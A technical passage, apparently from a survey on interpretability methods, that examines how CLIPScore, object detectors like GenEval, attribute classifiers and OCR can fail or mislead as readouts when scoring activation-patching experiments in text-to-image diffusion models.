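The same team built a benchmark called ARO, in which CLIP must choose between a correct caption and a rearranged one. When the captions swapped attributes, as in "the black jacket and the blue sky" and "the blue jacket and the black sky", CLIP chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For "to the left of" and "to the right of", with 7,741 cases each, it was right 49% of the time. An experimenter who patches a model to move a cat to the other side of a dog therefore can't expect CLIPScore to detect the change.

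Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, used pairs of pictures as well as pairs of captions. Each of their 400 examples has two captions with the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants", and one picture for each. They counted successes in three ways:

- The text score requires each picture to match its own caption better than the other caption.
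- The image score requires each caption to match its own picture better than the other picture.
- The group score requires both.

| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.50% | 88.50% | 85.50% |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 30.75% | 10.50% | 8.00% |
| Random scores | 25.00% | 25.00% | 16.67% |

The image score is the closest to an ordinary patching experiment, which fixes the caption and compares two pictures. CLIP did worse than random on it. This happens when a model gives a higher score to one picture whatever the caption, because one of the two comparisons then always fails. Taking the difference between the two captions' scores for the same picture removes that bias. The text score shows how much this helps, since it requires the difference to be positive for one picture and negative for the other. CLIP's text score was only slightly above chance.

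Some Winoground examples come from a single photo series, with the same people and a similar background. On these, CLIP had an image score of 0%, while people scored 91.30%. The group is small, but it is relevant here because two runs with the same seed also tend to produce similar pictures.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues point out that some Winoground examples require common sense or knowledge of the world as well as sensitivity to word order. Simpler scenes avoid this problem. In *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested CLIP on computer-generated pictures of two objects, pairing each picture with the correct caption and a copy with the attributes swapped. CLIP's accuracy on three datasets was 56%, 51% and 50%.

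CLIP can make consistent errors about familiar objects. In *When are Lemons Purple?*, Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022) placed two fruits or vegetables side by side and had CLIP choose the color of one of them from five options. CLIP was almost perfect when the picture contained a single object. With two objects it fell below chance, and about 80% of the time it chose the other object's color, such as "purple" for a lemon beside an eggplant. They suggest this happens because the word "lemon" already implies yellow, so adding "purple" accounts for more of the picture. When they used unnatural colors, CLIP chose about equally between the two colors present. For a picture of a lemon beside an eggplant, the score for "a purple lemon" minus the score for "a yellow lemon" could therefore be positive before any patching.

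González-Chávez, Ruiz and colleagues (2022), in *Are metrics measuring what they should?*, tested CLIPScore on 5,000 pictures. They made captions worse in known steps and checked whether the score ranked them correctly. The rank correlation with the true order was 0.77 when they replaced a quarter or half of the words or used another picture's caption, and 0.23 when they shuffled the words. Failing to detect scrambled grammar does little harm in a patching experiment, where the captions are normally grammatical, but failing to detect a change in word order is a problem when the new order describes a different scene.

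### Counting and negation

CLIP distinguishes poorly between "three apples" and "four apples", even though the captions differ by a word. *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023) offers two explanations. First, exact numbers become rare in captions as the number of objects grows. For more than six objects, people tend to write "a group of" or "many". A search of 400 million image-text pairs for captions whose number matched an object detector's count found over 158,000 pictures for "two" and about 100 for "ten". Second, even when a caption gives the number, the noun is usually enough to identify the picture.

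The same paper introduces CountBench, a set of 540 pictures with 60 for each number from two to ten. *CountCLIP* (2024) reports that the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP chooses the right number 27.5% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Digits printed in a picture can also cause errors. For "nine hearts", CLIP retrieved a picture of eleven hearts with the number 9 printed on it.

*Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* improved CLIP's counting by fine-tuning it on about 200,000 counting examples, each an image with one caption giving the right number and another giving a wrong one. *CountCLIP* tried the method with 2,000 examples and much smaller batches, and its best accuracy was 28.9%, barely better than CLIP without fine-tuning.

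Negation is rarer still, appearing in at most 0.7% of pretraining captions, according to *Not Just What's There* (2026). In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) tested models on 79,000 examples and found that they often performed at chance. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) reports that training on captions with negation has not solved the problem. In *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, Quantmeyer (2024) used causal tracing to locate parts of CLIP's text encoder that process negation, so the model does not simply skip the word "no".

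CLIPScore can mislead researchers when they test whether an intervention removed an object. If a patch removes a man's spectacles, the image's score against "a man without spectacles" may fall, because that caption still contains the word "spectacles". A fall in the score against "a man wearing spectacles" is a safer sign of removal, although a ruined picture would also lower that score.

### How a successful patch can look inert

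Suppose the corrupted prompt is "a red cube and a blue sphere" and the clean prompt is "a blue cube and a red sphere". If copying one layer's activation from the clean run into the corrupted run makes the two objects swap colors, that layer carries information about which color belongs to which object.

A simplified model shows why the score may not change. Suppose CLIP's vector for a picture is the sum of four parts, one each for red, blue, cube and sphere. The picture contains the same four parts before and after the patch, so neither the sum nor its cosine with any caption changes. The table gives invented cosines for this patch and three others. The new caption describes the clean prompt's scene, and the old caption describes the corrupted prompt's.

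| What the patch does | New caption, before | New caption, after | Paired difference, before | Paired difference, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube and sphere exchange colors | 0.311 | 0.311 | −0.001 | 0.001 |
| Cube turns blue, sphere stays blue | 0.311 | 0.290 | −0.001 | 0.000 |
| Three apples become four | 0.298 | 0.299 | −0.002 | 0.000 |
| A single red cube turns blue | 0.240 | 0.300 | −0.060 | 0.055 |

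For the exchange of colors, the raw effect is zero with the new caption alone and 0.002 with the paired difference. With CLIP's scale at 100, a difference of 0.002 changes the odds between the captions by a factor of only 1.2, while the change for the single cube multiplies them by about 100,000. Normalizing doesn't help because the clean picture also scores about 0.311, which makes the denominator close to zero.

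The score for the partial swap in the second row is even more misleading. Red has disappeared from the picture, so the score against the new caption falls by 0.021. Ranking layers by this score would put a layer that moves one of the two colors below layers that have no effect.

Running more seeds helps only if CLIP can tell the captions apart more often than chance, which is 50%. At 56% accuracy, as on the first of Koishigarina and colleagues' datasets, it would take roughly 280 pictures for the success rate to be two standard errors above chance.

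The captions for three apples and four apples differ by one word, so CLIPScore can change when an intervention adds an apple. But an effect of 0.001 or 0.002 is easy to lose among the effects of changes in the apples' size, color or background. If the average over many seeds stays near zero, we can't tell from the score alone whether the layer has no effect on number or CLIP can't detect the effect.

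A simple check is to score the clean and corrupted pictures before patching. If the readout can't separate them, it can't measure a patch that turns one into the other. The two captions in a paired difference should also be identical except for the attribute under study, because other differences in the text can also affect the score. In *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, Tran and Rossetto (2025) used 190 search queries to rank about a million video frames, and even trivial edits to punctuation changed the results.

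### Each encoder keeps the binding

Koishigarina and colleagues found that CLIP's vectors do contain information about binding, so a lack of that information does not explain these failures. For each object, they trained a linear classifier to predict its attribute, such as the color of the cube, from one encoder's vectors alone. They tested it on combinations of object and attribute that were absent from its training data. Accuracy was 95% to 99% for pictures and 99% to 100% for texts, compared with 12% or 25% for guessing.

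High accuracy alone doesn't prove that binding is present. As a control, the researchers trained encoders to list the attributes in a scene without linking them to objects, and the classifiers still reached 66% accuracy on pictures and 85% on texts. They did clearly better on CLIP's own vectors. In a harder task, detecting a single red sphere among many green spheres and red cubes, a classifier on CLIP's image vectors was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects, while matching the pictures with captions stayed at chance.

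Binding is mostly lost when CLIPScore compares an image with a text, because the two encoders represent it along nearly orthogonal directions. The cosine similarity between the weights of the image classifiers and those of the text classifiers was only 0.09 to 0.20. The binding components therefore add almost nothing to the cosine between the full vectors, however much information each contains.

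This suggests a measurement that needs no caption. An experimenter could train a classifier to predict the cube's color from CLIP's image vectors, then apply it to the patched pictures. The classifier would need labeled examples, and it could be accurate on tidy computer-generated scenes but not on the distorted pictures that some patches produce.

### How far the repairs go

If the two encoders merely disagree about directions, a small correction might be enough. LABCLIP, which Koishigarina and colleagues propose, leaves both encoders unchanged and multiplies the text vector by a learned matrix A:

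score(image, text) = f_image · (A f_text)

The matrix A was trained on captions with their attributes swapped, so that each picture had to match its true caption better than the swapped one. This raised accuracy on the three computer-generated datasets from 50–58% to 94–97%, which shows that the information was recoverable. However, each matrix was trained on the same kind of scenes it was tested on. On ARO's photographs, a matrix trained on COCO raised accuracy only from 63% to 69% for attributes, but from 63% to 82% for relations.

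*Flow-CLIP* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also compares individual words with parts of the picture. It starts with a linear map like LABCLIP's. For each word or word fragment, it then finds the image patches that match better than average and uses them to adjust the word's vector. It averages the resulting change in the match over the caption and adds this average to the overall score. The table compares versions trained on COCO. Every test has one right caption and one wrong one.

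| Test | CLIP | Linear map only | Flow-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes in photographs (ARO) | 63.2% | 71.0% | 76.0% |
| Relations in photographs (ARO) | 63.4% | 84.2% | 86.2% |
| Exchanged attributes (ABC-6K) | 64.1% | 71.1% | 78.3% |
| Spatial relations (COCO) | 46.9% | 49.9% | 48.5% |
| Two objects, computer-generated (PUG) | 51.0% | 50.6% | 55.1% |
| Two objects, computer-generated (CLEVR) | 48.1% | 45.0% | 56.1% |

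The scenes in the last two rows are the most similar to the cube and sphere example. A linear map trained on photographs doesn't improve results on these scenes, which suggests that LABCLIP succeeded on such scenes because it was trained on similar ones. Flow-CLIP helps a little, but at 55% or 56%, detecting a perfect swap of colors would still take hundreds of pictures. Neither method makes CLIPScore usable for spatial relations.

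Some of the gain on photographs also comes from the captions alone. When Wei and colleagues replaced each photograph with an unrelated one, LABCLIP still chose the original caption in 65% of the relation tests, compared with 81% for the right photograph. A scorer can achieve this by learning that people ride horses more often than horses ride people. To discourage it, Flow-CLIP's training rewards a larger gap between the two captions on the right picture than on an unrelated one:

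[s(right picture, true) − s(right picture, false)] − [s(other picture, true) − s(other picture, false)]

The raw effect of a patch on a paired difference has the same form, but it compares the patched and corrupted pictures instead of the right and unrelated ones. Any fixed preference for one caption cancels out. Patching experiments that use a repaired scorer should therefore report the change in the paired difference, since the difference for a single picture may partly reflect which caption is more plausible.

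### When the generator also relies on CLIP

Generators that encode their prompts with CLIP, such as Stable Diffusion 1.4, may share these weaknesses. Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that such generators depict relations between objects poorly, and speculate that the generator Imagen handles composition better because it uses the language model T5 instead. *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* provides more direct evidence. A generator trained with the paper's improved text encoder produced the requested number of objects more reliably, though its training also included the counting pictures, which may explain part of the gain.

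If the image model and CLIPScore both fail to bind attributes to the right objects, a patching experiment can fail before the first patch. Suppose the clean prompt asks for a blue cube and a red sphere, but the model draws a red cube and a blue sphere. CLIPScore gives the image a high score, so the experimenter concludes that the clean run worked. Patches from that run can't restore the correct arrangement because the run never produced it, and every layer appears to have no effect.

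The generator may also get the colors right without CLIPScore detecting it. This is plausible because CLIP's text vectors retain binding, and Stable Diffusion receives a vector for every token, while CLIPScore compares one vector for the whole caption with one for the whole image. In that case, some layers do control binding, but the score is just as flat. Inspecting the clean images, or checking them with a detector that doesn't depend on CLIP, shows whether the generator got the colors right. Switching to a generator with a T5 encoder doesn't, because CLIPScore would still be unable to detect the correct arrangement.

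### Where CLIPScore is still a reasonable choice

These failures matter much less when the experiment concerns a single object or a style. If a patch turns a car into a truck, or a photograph into a Monet, the two captions contain different content words, and CLIP's training rewards detecting such differences. Yamada and colleagues' nearly perfect result for the color of a single object supports this, as does CLIPScore's correlation of 0.77 in the word-replacement test.

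CLIPScore is also continuous and takes little compute. Each caption needs to be encoded only once, and each image takes one pass through the image encoder.

The original CLIP may be better than a repaired version for testing whether an intervention produced a particular object, such as whether a patch produced a truck. Such a test doesn't need better binding, and the repairs can make CLIP less accurate at recognizing objects. After training on COCO, Flow-CLIP's accuracy at naming the main object in a picture fell from 54.7% to 47.0% on ImageNetV2, which has 1,000 categories, and from 64.5% to 58.0% on CIFAR-100, which has 100. LABCLIP also lost a little accuracy on such tasks.

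## Classifiers and detectors as the readout: ablating heads that place objects

A classifier assigns an image to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "red" or "blue". A detector also locates each object, usually by drawing a box around it. With these tools, a researcher can check separately whether a cube is present, whether it is blue, and whether it is to the left of a sphere, instead of using one CLIPScore for all three. Both tools make almost no mistakes on very simple pictures but make more on natural images, and a patch can make those mistakes more common.

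### Two shapes on a gray background

In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) trained small diffusion transformers from scratch on 128-by-128-pixel images simple enough to score almost without error. Each image shows a red object and a blue object on a gray background. The objects are two different shapes, chosen from a circle, a triangle and a square. Each prompt asks for one of eight spatial relations between them, such as a red square to the upper left of a blue circle.

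Because the colors are flat and the outlines simple, the scorer doesn't need a neural network. It separates the objects from the background by brightness in each color channel, traces their outlines and counts the corners. Three corners make a triangle, four make a square, and more than four make a circle. An object counts as red if its average red value is within 25 of the maximum (255) and its green and blue values are within 25 of zero. Each picture then receives four scores of 0 or 1:

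- Color is 1 if both colors in the prompt appear.
- Shape is 1 if both shapes appear.
- Binding is 1 if exactly one object matches each full description, such as one red square and one blue circle.
- Spatial relation is 1 if the binding is right and the two objects are also in the right positions.

For the last score, the program subtracts the second object's center from the first's, which gives a horizontal offset Δx and a vertical offset Δy, with y increasing downwards. The main results use a loose rule, under which "above" requires Δy < −8 pixels, whatever Δx is, and "upper right" requires both Δx > 8 and Δy < −8. Under a strict rule, "above" also requires the objects to be within 5 pixels of vertical alignment.

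The researchers then ablated attention heads, removing a head's contribution instead of replacing it with one from another run. The main model for this experiment has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and represents every word by a fixed random vector plus its position in the prompt. When they removed the contribution of L2H8 (head 8 in layer 2) from the relation words, relation accuracy fell from 67% to 33%. When they removed the contribution of L4H3 from the object words, shape accuracy fell from 90% to 76%. Ablating other heads in the same way had little effect, so these drops are not just the damage that any ablation causes.

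The fall to 33% may mean that the model has lost nearly all its ability to place objects according to the relation words. Two objects placed at random without overlapping satisfy the loose rule for "above" a little under half the time and the one for "upper right" about a fifth of the time. So if the relation words had no effect, the model would still score about 30% across the eight relations. Under the strict rule, it would score only 12.5%.

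### Why four scores are more useful than one

CLIPScore would probably have missed the effect of ablating L2H8, because the picture can still contain a red square and a blue circle in the wrong places, and CLIP is at chance on "left" and "right". CLIPScore might have dropped when ablating L4H3 produced the wrong shapes, but a lower score could equally mean a wrong color or a blurred picture. With four scores, the researchers could see that L2H8 mainly affects position and L4H3 mainly affects shape.

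The scores are not independent, however. A picture with a missing square fails on shape, and therefore also on binding and spatial relation. Dividing relation accuracy by binding accuracy gives the share of pictures with the right positions among those with the right objects. This helps explain what happened when Wang and colleagues added the word "the" before the second object in prompts for a model that uses the T5 text encoder:

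| Prompt | Binding | Relation (loose) | Relation ÷ binding | Mean Δx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without "the" | 82.0% | 80.8% | 99% | −0.8 pixels |
| With "the" | 89.4% | 49.8% | 56% | −33.7 pixels |

The extra word made the model much worse at placing the objects but no worse at drawing them. Mean Δx should be near zero because the prompts cover all eight relations. The value of −33.7 therefore shows that the model tended to put the first object too far to the left rather than placing the objects at random, a pattern that a relation score of 0 or 1 can't reveal.

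When several scores fall together, the result is harder to interpret. In the T5 model, hiding the relation word from the image had little effect, but hiding the second shape word cut shape, binding and relation accuracy by 50%. Relation accuracy could have fallen only because shapes were missing. To test whether the shape word also carries the relation, the researchers subtracted a vector for "lower left" from its embedding and added three times the vector for another direction. The objects moved in the new direction and kept their shapes and colors, so the shape word carries information about position.

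In a model with a CLIP text encoder, ablating two heads in the first layer reduced relation accuracy towards chance, but it also somewhat reduced the scores for color, shape and binding. These heads matter most for position, but ablating them does not isolate position as well as ablating L2H8 does.

Even this scorer depends on the pictures staying similar to the training images. If an ablation lowered a red square's intensity from 255 to 220, a person would still call it red, but the picture would fail on color, binding and relation. Natural images allow many more such errors, because objects such as dogs can't be identified by a simple rule about corners.

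### GenEval: a detector for ordinary objects

GenEval is a widely used set of tests for text-to-image models that handles natural images. Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GENEVAL*, wrote 553 prompts for six tasks: one object, two objects, counting, color, position, and different colors for two objects. The scoring has up to four steps, depending on the task:

1. Mask2Former, a detector trained on the COCO photographs, looks for 80 kinds of objects. It gives each one a box, an outline and a confidence score, and GenEval keeps those with a confidence above 0.3.
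2. For counting, GenEval compares the number of objects with the number in the prompt. Here it raises the minimum confidence to 0.9, because the detector tends to produce extra boxes when a picture contains several objects of the same kind.
3. For position, it compares the centers of the boxes and requires a minimum distance between them that depends on the size of the boxes.
4. For color, it crops the picture to the object's box and paints the background gray. CLIP then compares the result with descriptions that differ only in the color word, and GenEval takes the best match.

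GenEval counts an image as correct only if every required element passes. If an image fails, GenEval also reports the reason, such as a missing object or a wrong count.

The choices in steps 2 and 4 strongly affect how well GenEval agrees with people. Raising the confidence threshold for counting increased Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, from 0.37 to 0.65. For the colors of two objects, kappa was 0.01 when CLIP was given the whole image, 0.33 after cropping, 0.47 with a gray background, and 0.49 with both. Yamada and colleagues found that CLIP often confuses the colors of two objects, and GenEval avoids most of this confusion by giving CLIP one object at a time.

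To validate the scores, Ghosh and colleagues collected 6,000 human annotations of 1,200 images. GenEval's verdicts matched the annotators' 83% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. On images where all five annotators gave the same verdict, GenEval's agreement rose to 91%. CLIPScore's overall agreement was 80%, even with a threshold tuned separately for each task. CLIPScore did slightly better on single objects and single colors, but GenEval was 22 percentage points better on counting.

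A detector can agree with people on most pictures and still fail to identify the ones that are wrong. On the single-object task, nearly all the pictures were correct, so almost any scorer that usually answered "correct" would agree with people. GenEval's kappa on this task was about 0, which means it agreed with people about as often as expected by chance. Likewise, in a patching experiment where most patches do nothing, a detector could look accurate without being able to find the few patches that work.

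The validation study also identified three kinds of pictures that cause errors. If an object has holes, the outline may include the background visible through them, which can lead to the wrong color. Overlapping objects of the same kind can end up in one box, which reduces the count. Clip art and other simple drawings differ too much from the photographs in the detector's training data. The detector is also limited to 80 categories. These include people but not fingers, so GenEval can't count fingers.

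### An intervention scored by object presence

*Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (Baek, Lew and colleagues, 2026) used GenEval's two-object prompts to score an intervention in FLUX.1-dev, which sometimes leaves out an object the prompt asks for. For each attention head, the researchers trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict from the object word's key vector whether the object would appear in the final image. The best probe was 91% accurate.

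They then calculated the average difference between key vectors for missing and present objects. They added this "omission" direction in the 300 heads, out of 1,368, with the most accurate probes, during the first 15 of 30 denoising steps. They expected a stronger signal that an object was missing to make the model draw it. The table gives the share of correct images, including those for longer prompts they wrote themselves.

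| Intervention | Two objects | Six objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| Omission direction in the best 300 heads | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| Opposite direction in the same heads | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Random direction in the same heads | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| Omission direction in the worst 300 heads | 0.81 | 0.15 |

The opposite direction made the model omit more objects, good evidence that the direction matters. The random direction is an equally important control because, with six objects, it produced a gain of 0.12, more than half of the 0.22 gain from the omission direction. Without it, the whole improvement would have seemed to come from the omission signal.

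A second test used 100 pictures in which the original model had left out an object. Applying the intervention to the missing object's word made the object appear in 70% of them. In a control that applied the intervention to the word for an object already present, the missing object appeared in 14%.

Object presence is a limited measure, though, because the intervention sometimes added extra copies of an object. A detector that checks only for "a book" will accept a picture with three books. Counting the objects separately would detect the extra copies.

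The experiment also shows why it is risky to apply a detector to unfinished images. At each denoising step, one can estimate the final image from the current noisy one. Labels for these estimates matched labels for the final images only 40.9% of the time in the early steps, compared with 96.5% in the intermediate steps, mainly because the objects had not appeared yet in the early estimates. If a detector doesn't find an object in an early estimate, that is therefore weak evidence that the object will be missing from the final image.

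### How classifier errors distort an effect

Suppose a classifier checks whether each picture contains some attribute, and let p be the true share of pictures that do. If it recognizes the attribute with probability α_1 when it is present, and correctly reports its absence with probability α_0, the expected measured share is

measured share = α_1 · p + (1 − α_0) · (1 − p)

Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, use this model to study how accurately classifiers measure the mix of men and women in generated faces. They had people label about 9,000 images from each of two face generators and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion. With a classifier that was about 97% accurate, the estimate of one gender's share was off by 4.98% of its true value. With CLIP as the classifier for the Stable Diffusion images, the error was as high as 9.14%. Correcting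 for the known error rates reduced these errors to 0.62% and 0.05%.

Whether errors of this size matter depends on how large the effect is. They would hardly change the result of Zaleska and colleagues, whose intervention removed most of the distance from the target mix of men and women. But Teo and colleagues point out that one earlier method reported a relative improvement in fairness of only 2.35%, smaller than any of the errors Teo and colleagues found for the two face generators.

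For an intervention, the formula leads to two quite different problems. If the error rates are the same before and after the patch, then

measured effect = (α_1 + α_0 − 1) · true effect

With both accuracies at 0.9, a true effect of 20 percentage points appears as 16. All effects shrink by the same factor, so the ranking of layers stays the same.

The more serious problem is that a patch can change the classifier's error rates. Suppose the true share is 0.6 before and after a patch, but the patch blurs the picture and lowers α_1 from 0.9 to 0.7. The measured share then falls 12 points, from 0.58 to 0.46, even though the attribute is just as common as before. Accuracy on ordinary images therefore isn't enough to validate a classifier for patched ones.

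### GenEval's drift from human judgment

Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) provide evidence in *GenEval 2* that a detector's error rates change with the source of the pictures. They collected 23,226 human annotations of pictures from eight generators and compared them with GenEval's scores. The table shows seven of these generators. Its last column is calculated from the formula above, with a fixed error rate of 15% in both directions.

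| Generator | GenEval score | Human score | Human − GenEval | GenEval score expected with 15% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.3 | 44.8 |
| SD-XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 | 54.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 | 68.9 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.2 | 66.2 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 | 76.4 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 | 79.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 | 80.2 |

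Kamath and colleagues attribute the growing gap to benchmark drift: GenEval's detector and CLIP are less reliable on pictures from newer generators. The last column suggests that drift explains only part of the gap. With Stable Diffusion 2.1, GenEval's wrong acceptances and wrong rejections largely cancel. A better generator produces mostly correct pictures, so most of the remaining errors are wrong rejections. A fixed error rate would therefore produce about 13 points of the 17.7-point gap they observed for Gemini.

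However, people rated Gemini above Qwen-Image and Bagel, while GenEval ranked it below both. A fixed error rate can't explain this change in ranking, so the error rates must differ between generators. They could also differ between patched and unpatched pictures from a single generator.

For example, dining tables in COCO usually appear from above, with chairs or people around them. When Bagel drew a table by itself, the detector labeled it a bench with a confidence of 0.86, and GenEval counted the dining table as missing. The positions of objects can also cause GenEval to score a correct picture as wrong. If a suitcase is under a table, their bounding boxes overlap so much that GenEval is likely to reject the picture.

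More recently, *EPIC* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to recheck 227 pictures from a new image-generation method, all of which the original GenEval scorer had rejected. GPT-5.5 labeled 190 of them (83.7%) correct. The disagreements included counting, position and color. Because GPT-5.5 rechecked only rejected pictures, this doesn't show how many pictures GenEval wrongly accepted, and GPT-5.5 can make mistakes too. Still, the result suggests that a GenEval failure is now weak evidence that a picture is wrong.

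### Confident labels for damaged pictures

A patched picture can be further from a classifier's training data than anything a normal generator produces. It may be blurred or half-formed, or have the texture of one object and the outline of another. *DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) reports that detector-based scoring often fails on artistic styles and is sensitive to distortions and texture artifacts. The paper doesn't test patched pictures, but patches can cause these kinds of changes.

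A typical classifier divides a total probability of 1 among its categories, even if none of them fits. Suppose a classifier of car color gives a gray smear a logit of 1 for "red" and −1 for "blue". It then assigns "red" a probability of 88%, which compares red only with blue and doesn't show whether the picture contains a car.

Detectors, by contrast, can return no detections. This makes them safer for testing whether an intervention adds an object, because a ruined image will usually count as a failure. For testing removal, they share CLIPScore's weakness of counting a ruined image as a success.

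Style removal has the same problem. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) removes styles and objects from Stable Diffusion with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. To remove the "Cartoon" style, it selects features that are much more active for cartoon prompts than for others and multiplies them by a negative number during generation. This goes further than setting them to zero and could push the activations off-distribution.

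They evaluate the method on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 objects that measures both removal of the unwanted concept and retention of others. The retention scores can reveal damage to other styles. But if removal only means that a classifier no longer labels the image "Cartoon", a ruined picture and a good photograph both count as successes. Telling them apart would require a separate check of the pictures made from cartoon prompts.

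### Hard labels and margins

A hard label is the category a classifier assigns, without its confidence. It changes only when the score crosses a threshold, so a large effect can leave it unchanged. The margin is the logit for the new category minus the logit for the old one, so it also measures changes that don't cross the threshold. The table gives invented margins for "blue" minus "red" in pictures from four seeds. When the margin is positive, the classifier labels the picture "blue".

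| Seed | Before | After patch 1 | After patch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3.0 | −1.0 | −3.0 |
| B | −2.0 | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| C | −1.5 | −0.2 | −1.5 |
| D | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Pictures labeled blue | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Mean margin | −1.70 | −0.33 | −1.53 |

The two patches are equally effective when measured by hard labels, but patch 1 has an effect of 1.38 on the mean margin and patch 2 only 0.18. Patch 1 brings every car closer to blue, while patch 2 changes a single picture that was already close to the threshold. A test on only seeds A, B and C would show no effect on hard labels for either patch.

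Wang and colleagues' results show how a threshold can hide an effect. For their model with random word vectors, adding "the" before both objects reduced relation accuracy from 84.3% to 83.3% under the loose rule, but from 75.8% to 61.4% under the strict rule. The objects were usually still on the correct side of each other, but their positions were less exact. The offsets Δx and Δy are the natural margin for this task because they measure how far an object is from the boundary between two relations.

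A detector's confidence threshold has the same effect. If a patch raises the detector's confidence in a book from 0.05 to 0.28, GenEval still counts the book as absent. A further increase to 0.31 changes the result from failure to success.

Continuous scores also allow researchers to estimate the effects of many components at once. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, wanted to know which features of a diffusion model influence the gender, age or race of the people it draws. They trained a small classifier and used its probability for a category, such as "female", as the readout F. For feature i, with value s_i and baseline value s_i′, the attribution score is

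(s_i − s_i′) · ∫ ∂F/∂s_i dα

where α runs from 0 to 1 as all the features move in a straight line from their baseline values to their actual values. The score is large if the feature has changed a lot and the probability is sensitive to it along the way. A hard label wouldn't work here. It stays constant until it suddenly changes, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Shi and colleagues then scaled the highest-scoring features, or added a constant to them, to change the mix of people in the pictures. This second step is necessary because a gradient only predicts what an intervention will do.

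GenEval 2 also replaces hard labels with continuous scores. Each of its 800 prompts contains three to ten "atoms" (objects, attributes, numbers or relations). The best generator got every atom right in only 35.8% of the images that people checked. The automatic scorer, Soft-TIFA, takes the geometric mean of a vision-language model's probabilities that each atom is correct, so one very low probability lowers the whole score.

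With the resulting scores, a correct picture ranked above an incorrect one 94.5% of the time, compared with 91.6% for TIFA, an older method that marks each answer right or wrong. The continuous scores may not explain the whole improvement, because TIFA also uses questions written by a language model, and those questions can leave out parts of a long prompt.

The margin is a logit difference computed from the classifier's logits, not those of the model under study. It therefore shows changes that are barely visible in a probability near 0 or 1. For example, a rise in probability from 0.990 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to the margin. Like other logit differences, the margin has the weakness that a patch can bring it closer to zero by ruining the picture.

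### Checking the classifier on patched pictures

The most direct safeguard is to label some patched pictures by hand and compare the labels with the classifier's. The pictures should come from patches at several layers and include some with no apparent effect, since the classifier may have missed an effect there. With 200 pictures and an error rate of 10%, the standard error of that rate is about 2 percentage points. The experimenter also needs to estimate the error rate on unpatched pictures, because a difference between the two rates creates false effects.

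If the two accuracies for patched pictures are known, the earlier formula gives a corrected share:

p = (measured share − (1 − α_0)) / (α_1 + α_0 − 1)

In the example with the blurred pictures, the measured share was 0.46, α_1 was 0.7 and α_0 was 0.9. The formula gives (0.46 − 0.1) / 0.6 = 0.6, the true share. The correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, which happens when the classifier is close to guessing.

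Adding a "none of these" category prevents ruined pictures from counting as successes. Suppose a classifier with only two options labels 10 of 100 cars blue before a patch and 40 afterwards. With a third option, it might label 12 of the patched pictures blue, 45 red and 43 neither. In that case, the patch created at most a couple of blue cars and damaged nearly half the pictures. Rejecting unclear pictures with a minimum confidence is easier, but it doesn't catch confident mistakes such as the bench at 0.86. Training the extra category on damaged pictures, including some from real patches, is more likely to work.

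Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to check each answer separately also applies here. If the margin rises only because the logit for "red" fell, the patch may have removed the color or the car.

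## Text recognition as the readout: locating the layers that write words

Some prompts ask for a word in the picture, as in 'A sign that says "STOP"'. For these prompts, an experimenter can score a patch with optical character recognition (OCR), software that finds text in an image and returns it as a string of characters. The prompt gives the exact string that should appear, so the experimenter doesn't have to decide what counts as blue or as a bench. Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) used this readout in *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* to find the attention layers that determine which word a model writes.

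### Changing one word, one layer at a time

The experiment used two sets of 400 prompts. SimpleBench repeats the sign template with different words, while CreativeBench has more varied scenes, such as a garden with a word written among the flowers. For each prompt, the researchers made a second prompt with the same template and a different word. They used 100 prompts from each set to choose the layers and kept the other 300 for testing.

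The researchers patched only the keys and values that come from the text, one attention layer at a time. In SDXL and DeepFloyd IF, every layer receives the same text vectors, so they could give one layer the new prompt and the others the old one, as in LocoGen. That doesn't work in Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3), where each layer changes the text vectors before passing them on. For SD3, they first ran the new prompt and stored its text keys and values, then copied those of one layer into the run with the old prompt.

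For each layer, they averaged how closely the text in the patched pictures matched the new word. They kept the layer with the highest average and any others within a fixed margin of it.

| Model | Attention layers tested | Layers chosen | Parameters in them | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 70 | 55, 56 and 57 | 15.7 million | 0.61% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 22 | 17 | 8.9 million | 0.21% |
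| SD3 | 24 | 10 | 4.7 million | 0.23% |

The shares are small partly because most of a model's parameters are outside these layers. By number, the selected layers are 4% to 5% of those tested in each model.

### Scoring the word

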